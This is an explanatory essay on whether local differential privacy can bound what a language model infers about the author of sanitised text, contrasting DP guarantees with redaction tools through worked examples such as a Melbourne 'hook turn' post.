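# Can differential privacy bound what a language model infers about the author of sanitised text?

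## Redacted text, attribute inference and the definition of differential privacy

Text sanitisation means changing a text to protect the people in it before releasing it. The most familiar kind is redaction, which deletes or masks selected words, usually names, places, dates and other identifiers, and leaves the rest unchanged. Other kinds replace words, add random noise to them or rewrite whole sentences. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on procedures that release data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, and researchers have since tried to apply it to text. Large language models have made that work more urgent, because they can often infer facts about an author that the text does not state.

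*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". (In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand side of the road.) The comment names no place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that its author was in Melbourne, because drivers use hook turns particularly there. Like all the examples in the paper, the comment is synthetic but closely modelled on real Reddit posts.

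That comment contains nothing for a redaction tool to remove. Suppose the author had also written about moving to Brunswick with Priya in March. A typical tool uses a recogniser to mark spans that look like a person, place or date and to score its confidence in each. The tool then masks every span that scores above a threshold. Staab and colleagues used a commercial recogniser from Microsoft's Azure service, set a low threshold of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replaced each character in the masked spans with an asterisk. This would mask "Brunswick", "Priya" and "March" but leave the hook turn, which is not a name, place or date.

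### What the attacker is after

Attribute inference means guessing a fact about a text's author that the text does not state, such as home city, age or occupation. In the formal version by Staab and colleagues, an attacker puts a user's text into a fixed prompt and passes it to an off-the-shelf language model. The model returns pairs of attributes and guessed values, such as (location, Melbourne) and (age, 47). A guess succeeds if it matches the truth, and by this measure GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right after redaction, against 86% before. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a defender. The text's author controls the text that is released, but not the attacker's model or prompt.

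Guessing an attribute is different from recovering the masked words. An attacker can be sure the author lives in Melbourne without recovering the name "Priya", and recovering "Priya" reveals a partner's name but not the author's age. But one attack can help with the other. The suburb is masked with nine asterisks, so an attacker who already believes the author lives in Melbourne can look for suburbs there with nine-letter names, such as Brunswick and Footscray.

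The distinction affects how people score redaction tools. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment whose author mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A tool that masks only one of these statements scores about one half on the usual measure, the share of sensitive text masked. The other statement still reveals the author's age, so the masking provides no protection against attribute inference.

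Inferring an attribute also does not identify the author, since millions of people live in Melbourne. But combining attributes reduces the number of people who fit. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025) describe the best-known case in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees. It removed names, addresses and social security numbers but left sex, zip code and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. Six people in the city shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code.

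In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) point out that an attacker can do harm without matching a record to a person. If a clinic's records for one day list only a handful of diagnoses, anyone who reads them and saw an acquaintance walk in that day can narrow down what may be wrong with the acquaintance without knowing which record is theirs. Attribute inference from a redacted post is similar, because it can reveal the author's illness, income or home town without revealing their name.

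### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the release, and many algorithms can have it. Unlike redaction, it does not start from a list of what is sensitive.

Take a randomised procedure M, one that draws on coin flips or some other source of chance, so that the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs. Call two inputs x and x′ neighbours if they differ in one protected unit, for instance one person's record in a database. According to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

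Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities here come only from the procedure's own random choices, not from how common a trait is in the population or what an attacker believes. The inequality also holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε.

The privacy budget, ε, sets how strong the guarantee is. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever the input, so it is perfectly private but useless. Changing one unit can raise the probability of an output by up to about 11% at ε = 0.1, and by a factor of up to about 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the inequality still holds, but the factor is about 22,000, so it rules out very little.

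A procedure must use randomness to satisfy differential privacy, unless it always gives the same output whatever its input. Suppose a deterministic procedure gives different outputs on two neighbouring inputs. The first output then has probability 1 on one input and probability 0 on the other. No finite ε satisfies the definition, because 0 multiplied by e^ε is still 0.

Many practical mechanisms satisfy a weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

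Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is roughly right, although Fioretto and colleagues note that the two are not exactly equivalent. Even a procedure that publishes its whole input with probability δ, and a blank page otherwise, satisfies the weaker inequality with ε = 0, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of people in the dataset. A single forum post has no such N, so whoever sanitises it has to choose δ directly, as the chance of complete exposure they will tolerate.

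The definition does not specify the unit of protection, which for text may be a word, a document or everything that one person wrote. If the unit is a word, the inequality compares the hook-turn post with versions that differ in a single word. If the unit is a document, it compares the post with any other post, so the same ε gives a much stronger guarantee.

Text is also hard to divide into the units that differential privacy protects. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that differential privacy gives meaningful protection only to information with clear borders, and that conversation has few. If Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob mentions it to Charlie, deleting everything Alice wrote leaves her secret in Bob's message. The paper is about the data used to train language models. The problem is milder for a fact about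 the author of a single text, but it returns when other people's posts mention that author.

### Randomised response to one question

The simplest procedure that satisfies differential privacy is randomised response, a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965, long before the definition existed. Suppose a survey asks the author of the post, "Do you live in Melbourne?" The author gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false one otherwise. At ε = 1, the probability of a true answer is 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, and the probability of a false one is about 27%.

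We can check the inequality by comparing the two possible authors. One who lives in Melbourne says "yes" with probability 0.73, and one who lives elsewhere says it with probability 0.27. The ratio is about 2.7, or e^1, and the calculation for "no" is the same. An attacker who thought both cases equally likely before hearing "yes" should put 73% on Melbourne afterwards. Further reasoning about that answer cannot justify a higher figure.

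Respondents can do all this with a coin. In the version that Fioretto and colleagues describe, the respondent flips once and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip decides the answer. A respondent whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for one whose true answer is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1.

The surveyor learns little from one such answer, but can learn a good deal from ten thousand by correcting the total for the known rate of lying.

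### Central and local differential privacy

In randomised response, each person randomises their own data before anyone else sees it. The alternative is the central model, in which a trusted curator collects the true data and randomises only the statistics it publishes.

Even statistics about many people need that noise. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can multiply each average by the number of employees, subtract the first total from the second and learn that the new employee earns $630,000. If the company had added noise to both averages, a reader could not tell how much of the change came from the new employee rather than the noise.

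Central noise can be small because one person has little effect on a total. Take a survey of 10,000 people at ε = 1. By the formulas of Dwork and colleagues, a curator who adds noise from the Laplace distribution to the count of "yes" answers gets a result with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. Randomised response estimates the same count with a standard deviation of about 96, but it does not require a trusted curator. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) presents the local model as the setting for people who do not trust whoever collects their data.

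A single released text belongs in the local model for a different reason: it is the whole dataset. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) defines the basic tool of local DP, the local randomiser, as a randomised algorithm that takes a database of size one. With only one record, replacing that record can turn the input into any other input, so every text is a neighbour of every other. Local DP accordingly requires, for any two texts t and t′ and every output z,

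Pr[M(t) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) = z].

If one person has written many posts, the input can be the entire collection. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) applies the same inequality this way to users who each hold several data points, so the guarantee covers all of a user's data points together.

Trusting whoever runs the software does not relax the requirement when each text is sanitised and published separately. Suppose a hospital, like a central curator, holds 10,000 patient letters, sanitises each one separately on its own machines and publishes all 10,000 results. Replacing one patient's letter with a different one changes only one published letter, so the inequality has to hold for that letter alone, and the other 9,999 do not help mask the change.

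At a small ε, the hook-turn post must produce any given output with almost the same probability as a pancake recipe would, so the output can preserve little of what the post says about traffic. Much of the work on text therefore uses metric DP, a relaxation in which the permitted ratio between output probabilities grows with the distance between the two inputs.

### How budgets add up

People rarely release just one thing about themselves. If the author answers two survey questions by randomised response, each at ε = 1, the pair of answers is 2-differentially private. The coin flips are independent, so the probability of a pair of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing the author's true answers changes each probability by a factor of at most e, and so changes the product by a factor of at most e². In general, the joint budget of several procedures is the sum of their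 separate budgets. Dwork and colleagues prove that this remains true when someone chooses each new question based on the earlier answers.

The rule applies when the same question is asked repeatedly. Five independent answers to "Do you live in Melbourne?" at ε = 1 each have a joint budget of 5, and five "yes" answers are about 148 times as probable from a Melburnian as from anyone else. The rule also applies to the words of a document. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding noise to each of n words at ε = 3 gives the document a budget of 3n.

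Other privacy standards can fail after a second release. One of them, k-anonymity, requires every record in a table to match at least k − 1 others in its identifying fields. Fioretto and colleagues construct two tables that each satisfy this requirement with k = 4, one of state employees and one of a credit firm's customers. They suppose an attacker knows that a woman called Marcia is in both. Only one credit score, 613, occurs in both of the groups she could belong to, so it must be hers. Differential privacy limits the combined loss in advance by adding up the privacy budgets of the releases, but k-anonymity provides no such limit.

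An accuracy figure such as GPT-4's 55% describes one attacker using one prompt on one collection of posts, but a guarantee has to cover untested attackers too. Before the sanitised text is released, any attacker has some odds that the author has one attribute value rather than another, such as Melbourne rather than Sydney. Reading the text changes those odds. For which sanitisers is there a finite limit, fixed in advance, on the factor by which the odds can change, for every attacker and every text the author might have written?

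## What the guarantee promises against an attacker who can reason without limit

Under local DP for whole texts, seeing the sanitised text can multiply an attacker's odds on one guess about the author against another by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds on Melbourne against Sydney can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7, whatever the author wrote and whatever model the attacker runs. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker reasons.

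### Post-processing

An attacker who has only the sanitised text must compute a guess from it. Call that computation f. It may be one prompt to a language model, a thousand prompts followed by a vote, or a program too slow for any existing computer. Take any set G of guesses, for instance the single guess "Melbourne", and let S be the set of outputs that lead f to a guess in G. The guess falls in G exactly when the output falls in S, so for any neighbouring inputs x and x′

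Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ G] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ G].

The guess therefore satisfies differential privacy with the same ε as the text. A language model usually makes random choices when it picks words. If those choices are independent of the sanitiser's, the inequality holds whatever the model chooses, and so it also holds on average.

Post-processing is any computation on a released output that does not use the original data again, and the proof shows that it cannot weaken the guarantee. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) treat this property as a requirement for any sound measure of privacy loss, because anyone can run any analysis on an output once it is public.

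The proof does not require f to be fast to compute. Most encryption protects a message only because the attacker lacks the computing power to break it. Differential privacy restricts the probabilities of the outputs, which do not depend on the attacker's computing power. Dwork and Roth note that virtually all the algorithms in their book keep their guarantee against adversaries with arbitrary computational power.

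### From texts to attributes

The definition compares texts, but the attacker wants an attribute. Let a and a′ be two values of the attribute, such as Melbourne and Sydney. People in Melbourne write many different texts, some more often than others, so the probability that a Melburnian's text leads to the output z is an average over texts:

Pr[z | a] = Σ_t Pr[t | a] · Pr[M(t) = z].

Let m be the smallest probability that any text has of producing z. By local DP, no text produces z with probability above e^ε · m. The average for Melbourne is therefore at most e^ε · m, while the average for Sydney is at least m. It follows that

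Pr[z | a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z | a′].

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about beliefs. The odds after reading z are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

Pr[a | z] / Pr[a′ | z] = (Pr[a] / Pr[a′]) · (Pr[z | a] / Pr[z | a′]) ≤ e^ε · (Pr[a] / Pr[a′]).

Exchanging a and a′ gives the matching lower limit, so the text cannot shrink the odds by more than a factor of e^ε either.

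A Bayes-optimal attacker knows every probability in that formula and applies the rule without error. No one with the same knowledge can guess more accurately, so a limit on this attacker's accuracy applies to every other attacker too. A weaker attacker, such as a language model, can still be overconfident. It might assign 95% probability to Melbourne after reading a garbled text, and no sanitiser can prevent that, but its guesses cannot be right more often than the bound allows.

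Percentages are easier to read than odds. An attacker who gives a value the probability p beforehand can give it at most

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^−ε)

afterwards. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, derive the same formula for a different attack, in which someone who knows every other record in a database tries to work out whether one particular person is in it. With a prior of 10%, the ceiling is about 23% at ε = 1, 69% at ε = 3 and 99.7% at ε = 8.

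If the attribute has k equally likely values, then after the attacker reads the text, every other value still has at least e^−ε times the probability of the most likely one. The attacker's best guess is therefore right at most e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) of the time. The table compares these limits with those for a common attribute and a rare one.

| ε | Belief after a 10% prior | Belief after a prior of 1 in 10,000 | Accuracy with 2 equally likely values | Accuracy with 100 equally likely values |
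|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.2% | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 23% | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee is almost empty for a home city but still worth something to an author with a rare disease.

Some procedures reach these ceilings. Suppose every text contains its author's city. Randomised response, extended to k cities, reports the true city with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise reports one of the others at random. It satisfies local DP, and an attacker who always guesses the reported city attains the accuracy in the last two columns. No general proof can therefore lower the ceilings, although a particular sanitiser may leak much less than the maximum allowed by its ε.

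Accuracy figures need to be compared with the prior. If 60% of a forum's users live in Melbourne, an attacker who always guesses Melbourne is right 60% of the time without reading any posts. At ε = 1, an attacker who reads the sanitised posts can be at most about 80% sure that their author lives in Melbourne.

Kazan and colleagues report critics' objection that a limit on ratios measures the wrong thing, because people care a good deal about a small rise in a risk that is already high and may not mind a large relative rise in one that stays tiny. They respond by also bounding the rise in percentage points, which, for any prior, is at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 1 the worst case is a rise of about 24 points, from 38% to 62%. At ε = 3 it is about 64 points, from 18% to 82%, and at ε = 8 about 96 points.

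The guarantee can also be stated without priors. Consider an attacker who tries to flag Melburnian authors and accepts wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. By the inequality above, the attacker can flag at most e^ε × 1% of the real Melburnians. That limit is 2.7% at ε = 1, 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. Kifer and colleagues present the corresponding result for databases, which they credit to the statisticians Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou.

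The weaker (ε, δ) version no longer limits how confident an attacker can become after seeing a single output, since a sanitiser that satisfies it may occasionally publish the whole text. It still limits how often the attacker can guess correctly. Repeating the averaging argument with δ added shows that, with k equally likely values, the best guess is right at most (e^ε + (k − 1)δ)/(e^ε + k − 1) of the time, which is less than δ above the earlier figure.

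### Better reasoning and more background knowledge

A stronger language model usually reasons better and knows more. Better reasoning doesn't weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Background knowledge enters the derivation through Pr[a], the attacker's belief about this author before reading the text, and Pr[t | a], the attacker's knowledge of how people with each attribute write. The bound holds for any values of these probabilities.

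Inferring a author's location from the phrase "hook turn" depends on knowing how people write. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker starts with a 10% probability that the author is in Melbourne, and knows that the phrase is 100 times as common in posts from there as in posts from elsewhere. After reading the original post, the attacker raises that probability to about 92%. A better-informed attacker might know that the true figure is 10,000 times, and reach 99.9%. If the author instead releases only a version sanitised at ε = 1, neither attacker can justify a probability above 23%.

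An attacker who has read the same person's remarks about trams and local football may already be 90% sure of a guess about them. At ε = 1, the sanitised post can raise that to about 96%. The guarantee limits how much the release changes the attacker's confidence, so it cannot make an attacker uncertain if they were already nearly sure.

Attackers have often succeeded by combining a release with outside information. Netflix published viewing records without names as training data for a competition, and people identified some of the subscribers by matching the records with entries on the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth argue that differential privacy neutralises such linkage attacks, because a procedure that satisfies the definition does so regardless of what other data exist. Kifer and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows everything about the procedure except the random bits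 it drew. The operator of a sanitiser can therefore publish its source code without weakening the guarantee.

The attacker's beliefs may also be wrong, and in that case the pure and relaxed definitions give different guarantees. Kifer and colleagues adapt an example that goes back to Dwork and McSherry. All 100 people in a dataset are Hispanic, but the attacker is certain that 99 of them are not and gives the last, Jessie, a 1% chance. The curator publishes the number of Hispanic people with a little normally distributed noise, and the result is 101.3. The attacker considers this result nearly impossible, but far less unlikely if Jessie is Hispanic, and so becomes almost certain that she is. If the curator had replaced Jessie's record with one that contained nothing specific to her, the attacker's estimate would have stayed at 1%.

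Pure ε-differential privacy rules out even this sort of jump, where the attacker is right by accident, but normally distributed noise satisfies only relaxed versions of the definition. It makes sense to judge the relaxed versions by how often large jumps happen when the attacker's beliefs are accurate. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows that these jumps are rare if δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. This condition is stricter than the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/n.

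### The conditions behind the bound

The bound on an attribute holds only if the guarantee protects the whole document, because the derivation compares the text with every other text the author might have written. If a sanitiser protects single words at ε each, two texts that differ in 50 words may have output probabilities that differ by a factor of e^(50ε). An author's home city can easily affect many words, through street names, spelling, and mentions of weather and sport.

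The output must also depend on the attribute only through the document, because the sum over texts leaves out every other route. A platform that publishes the time of each post reveals something about the author's time zone, however well it sanitises the words. Running a different sanitiser for Australian users also reveals something about the author's location, as does posting the sanitised text in a forum for Melbourne commuters.

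The guarantee also requires fresh, secret randomness. Software typically generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. For an attacker who learns the seed, the sanitiser is as deterministic as redaction, so the attacker can run it on candidate texts and see which ones produce the released output. Reusing noise is dangerous even if the seed stays secret. If a sanitiser adds the same random numbers to the numerical representations of two posts, an attacker can subtract one output from the other to remove the noise and get the exact difference between the representations.

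Finally, the budget has to count every release. Because budgets add up, three posts sanitised at ε = 1 can raise an attacker's prior from 10% to 69%, and eight can raise it to 99.7%. If a search engine keeps a copy of an original, no finite budget describes what the author has released. Posts that the author never sanitised count as background knowledge. They can change the attacker's beliefs by any amount, and the bound limits only what the sanitised text adds.

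### One person's data among many

For a single text, the bound limits how much the release can change an attacker's beliefs. This limit doesn't hold for a database, because the release also carries information about everyone else.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith illustrate this with a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. A health insurer that knew of no connection between the two reads the results, raises its premiums for smokers and lowers them for everyone else. If Alice smokes, the insurer's view of her risk changes a great deal, and it changes just as much if she never took part in the study. Kifer and colleagues make the same point with a real study, the first Cancer Prevention Study, which ended in 1972. Its findings can raise the premiums of a smoker born in the 1980s, whose data the researchers could not have used.

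Kasiviswanathan and Smith, developing an interpretation by Dwork and McSherry, compare two versions of the release. The attacker starts with some belief about the whole database, which may include any side information. In the real version, the curator runs the procedure on the true data. In the imagined version, the curator first replaces one person's record with a fixed default value. In both, the attacker sees the output and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Privacy fails if the same output would lead the attacker to substantially different conclusions in the two versions.

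Under ε-differential privacy, the two resulting probabilities for any given database differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The 2 comes from Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of the output twice, once for the database in question and once in the sum over all possible databases that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing Alice's record changes each of these by a factor of at most e^ε. The paper states its theorem with ε in one place and ε/2 in another. It proves that a procedure with budget ε/2 keeps the ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so a budget of ε gives a factor of at most e^(2ε).

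Kifer and colleagues reduce the factor to e^ε by changing the imagined replacement for Alice's record. Their curator draws it at random from the beliefs the attacker would hold about her after seeing everyone else's true records. The sums in Bayes' rule are then equal in both worlds and cancel. At ε = 1, this lowers the factor from about 7.4 to 2.7. The result is also easier to interpret, because whatever the attacker believes at the start, each conclusion about Alice stays within a factor of e^ε of what the attacker could have inferred from other people's data.

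Imagining the release without Alice's data is one way to separate what an attacker learns from her data from what they learn about the population. Kazan and colleagues describe two alternatives. Analysts can assume that the attacker already knows every record except Alice's, and so can learn only about her from the release. Or they can assume that people's records are independent of one another, which would be unreasonable for data on a contagious disease. None of this is necessary for a single sanitised text, because it is a database of one record and there are no other people in it to learn about. Analysts can simply compare the attacker's beliefs before and after seeing the text.

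### Why a useful database cannot promise more

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal for databases: nobody with access to one should be able to learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) traces the corresponding definition of disclosure through the older statistical literature. Under that definition, a release causes a disclosure whenever it lets someone determine a person's record more accurately than before.

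Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can meet the goal against every attacker. They illustrate this with the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is sensitive, and an attacker has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but a database that publishes average heights by nationality lets the attacker calculate her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

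The proof constructs such a remark for any useful release. Imagine a survey that will reveal whether most of a hospital's patients smoke, and suppose outsiders consider both answers equally likely. Someone who has seen the data also knows whether Alice has diabetes, and makes a true remark to the outsiders. If she has diabetes and most patients smoke, or if neither is the case, the remark is "Alice has diabetes exactly if most patients smoke". Otherwise it is "Alice has diabetes exactly if most patients do not smoke". Until the survey comes out, the remark reveals nothing about Alice's diagnosis, because each version was equally likely whether or not she has diabetes. Once the survey comes out, outsiders can combine its result with the remark to work out her diagnosis with certainty.

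Real statistics are rarely as unpredictable as a fair coin, so the full proof extracts nearly random bits from several of them and uses those bits to encrypt the secret. The attack works even if the release is noisy, because Dwork and Naor use a form of error correction that recovers the same bits from any answers that are accurate enough. The attack also needs little computation.

Dwork and Naor themselves call their attacker "arguably contrived", since the hint has to come from someone who knows both the data and the secret. The smoking study is a more ordinary case and needs no informant. Kasiviswanathan and Smith conclude from Dwork and Naor's result, and a related one by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, that no procedure that provides nontrivial information about a dataset can limit, for every possible prior, how much an attacker's beliefs change after seeing the output.

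Dwork (2011) explains that an encrypted message can be informative to its recipient and meaningless to an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. But with a database, the analyst and the adversary are the same party, so the adversary learns whatever the analyst learns.

The bound on a single text limits how much a reader's beliefs can change after seeing it, whatever the reader believed before. Dwork and Naor's impossibility result does not rule this out, because it assumes a useful release, one that reliably reveals something its readers did not know, and one text sanitised at ε = 1 cannot do that. If readers thought a yes-or-no fact about the text was equally likely to be true or false, they can be at most 73% sure of it afterwards. This limit applies to the topic of the post as much as to the author's city. A larger ε lets more of the meaning through, but it also raises the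 limit on every inference about the author by the same formula.

Sanitised texts can become useful again if many people release them. Ten thousand posts sanitised at ε = 1 may reveal a pattern across the population, as ten thousand randomised answers do. Readers can then apply the pattern to one of the authors, and their beliefs about that author may change by more than a factor of e^ε. The author's own post still accounts for a factor of at most e^ε.

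### Is it a privacy violation to infer something from other people's data?

The US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census led to an argument about what the guarantee promises. In a working paper on redistricting, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. They combined the ethnic makeup of each census block with the frequency of each surname in different ethnic groups. Predictions based on the differentially private data were about as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data, and they concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

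Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven other specialists in differential privacy and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that this was a mistake. They argued that the predictions reflect a relationship between names, places and ethnicity across the population. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction may change, although the voter's ethnicity has not. They wrote that counting such an inference as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". They took the accuracy of the predictions as evidence that the system worked as intended, because it preserved the statistical pattern while protecting each respondent's answers.

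By contrast, Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, consider Alice's privacy breached if someone uses differentially private answers to accurately infer her HIV status, which she wants to keep private, even if her record is not in the data.

Han and Wang show that an attacker can make such an inference with two queries. The attacker asks how many people share Alice's publicly known characteristics and how many of those people have the condition, then divides the second answer by the first to estimate the probability that Alice has it. Suppose the true answers are 1,000 and 700. At the noise scale Han and Wang consider typical for ε = 1, each answer has a standard deviation of about 35, and the estimate will usually be within four or five percentage points of the true 70%. They prove that the error approaches zero as the group grows. In their tests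 on 500,000 US census records, making ε small enough to eliminate these disclosures added so much noise that the answers were no longer useful for analysis. They conclude that differential privacy cannot provide both privacy and utility if such inferences count as violations.

The two sides agree on what differentially private data make possible but disagree about which harms a privacy guarantee should cover. Han and Wang have a point about the harm, since an employer who correctly guesses Alice's HIV status can mistreat her whatever the source of the guess. Dwork accepts that findings can hurt people, citing the example of Mary, a smoker whose premiums rise because of a study. But the same finding leads Mary to join a programme to stop smoking. Her premiums would have risen even if the study had left out her record, so preventing the harm would have meant suppressing the finding.

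The inference that the author of a sanitised post lives in Melbourne depends on two things. One is the general fact that people who write about hook turns tend to live there. Language models learn this from text that other people wrote, much as the insurer learned about smoking from other people's records. Differential privacy cannot remove that knowledge from a model. Even training the model with differential privacy, with each contributor's text as the protected unit, would limit only each contributor's influence, and an association that thousands of them share would survive.

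The attacker also needs to know that this author wrote about a hook turn, which they can learn only from the post. That fact is the author's own data even by the standard of Bun and colleagues, and local DP protects it by ensuring that no output is more than e^ε times as likely from the post as from the same post without the hook turn. When ε is small, an attacker who knows exactly who says "hook turn" may still have little idea whether this author said it.

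## Which conditions of the guarantee survive redaction

The bound on what a sanitised text reveals depends on randomness and on protection for every word. It must also hold whatever the attacker knows, and the privacy budgets of repeated releases must add up. Redaction meets none of these conditions. It does keep the post-processing property, which means that attackers cannot get more information out of a redacted text than it contains, however well they reason, but nobody knows how much it contains.

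### How a redaction tool works

Redaction tools differ in how they find the spans to mask. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and Gondimalla, 2026) compares four designs for companies that pass text to language models. One uses regular expressions, which match text in a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Another uses Microsoft's Presidio software with a model that labels names, places and dates. The other two combine a model for names with regular expressions for the rest. All four also remove the name of the person whose case the system is handling. Other tools instruct a large language model to find and mask sensitive spans (*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, 2026).

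The tool then decides which spans to mask. The pipeline in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) records the position, type and confidence of each span, and where two overlap, it keeps the one with higher confidence. In strict mode, it does not send the text if its confidence in any span is below 0.5. It replaces each remaining span with a numbered placeholder that gives its type, and stores what each placeholder stands for. If the same person always gets the same placeholder, a reader can still follow who did what.

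After these steps the example post might read: "I moved to PLACE_1 with PERSON_1 in DATE_1. I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The author publishes that version or sends it to a chatbot.

### Randomness and unmasked words

None of these steps needs chance, so redaction is normally deterministic and no finite ε satisfies the pure definition. The relaxed one does not help. For two texts that the tool redacts differently, it becomes

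1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which requires δ = 1. Every procedure satisfies the definition at δ = 1, including one that publishes the original.

Adding randomness does not help while other words pass through unchanged. Suppose a tool replaces each name with a random one from a long list. An attacker can no longer tell whether "Priya" is real. But the output contains the phrase "hook turn" with probability 1 for the hook-turn post and 0 for a pancake recipe, so δ must again be 1. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) makes the related point that Presidio protects only what it detects, whereas a mechanism that adds noise to every character does not depend on detection.

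Redaction satisfies a narrower definition than differential privacy. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) call a secret confidential if replacing it in the input with a generic mask leaves the distribution of the output nearly unchanged. A tool that masks every secret achieves this with ε and δ both 0, because the two inputs produce the same output. Zhao and colleagues note that such a tool still provides only trivial differential privacy.

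Confidentiality in this sense limits what the secret word itself adds to the output, but the rest of the sentence may still reveal the word. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024), the language model BART completes "he was stationed at" with plausible but wrong guesses after the word "Singapore" is masked. The paper proposes to measure privacy by the number, variety and quality of such completions. This measure can be misleading for attribute inference. If a model suggests five suburbs for a masked place and all five are in Melbourne, an attacker who can't tell which suburb is correct still learns the city.

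### Secrets without clear borders

A better tool might also mask the hook turn. Brown and colleagues argue that no tool can find everything of this kind, because sanitisation assumes that someone can formally specify, recognise and remove private information. That assumption is realistic for a phone number written as consecutive digits, but people can also spell out the digits of a social security number or give an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com".

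Many secrets have no format. In the example of Alice's divorce, Bob might reveal the divorce without mentioning it by asking her about custody of her children. To mask the question, a tool has to connect custody with divorce, then decide whether a later remark that Alice is single belongs to the same secret. Sometimes the context that makes a remark sensitive is not in the text, so even a human editor would miss it. Brown and colleagues conclude that sanitisation may either fail to protect people adequately or remove almost all the text.

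*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on where those borders lie. Its labels for 200 documents separate text that a tool must always mask, such as passwords, from text whose sensitivity depends on context. In a study with 85 participants, people agreed with the labels for 89.4% of the mandatory redactions and 94.1% of the safe text, but for only 47.7% of the contextual redactions.

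Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that algorithms of the time could not judge context, and that part of their argument is now dated. On the 48 documents that Brynjólfsson and colleagues used in their study of human participants, frontier language models with access to tools averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.77 for the people. But the score depends mainly on masking the mandatory text and usually does not fall when a tool leaves contextual text unmasked, so it is weak evidence about attribute inference. Better models also cannot find where a secret begins and ends if people do not agree on it. Local DP for whole texts avoids this problem because it protects every word without deciding which ones are sensitive.

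### Background knowledge and repeated releases

Whoever chooses which words to mask has to guess what an attacker could link to the author. The Massachusetts agency that left dates of birth in its health records did not anticipate that someone would buy the voter roll and match the records to it. A tool that masks place names but leaves "hook turn" hides the author's city only from attackers who don't associate the term with Melbourne.

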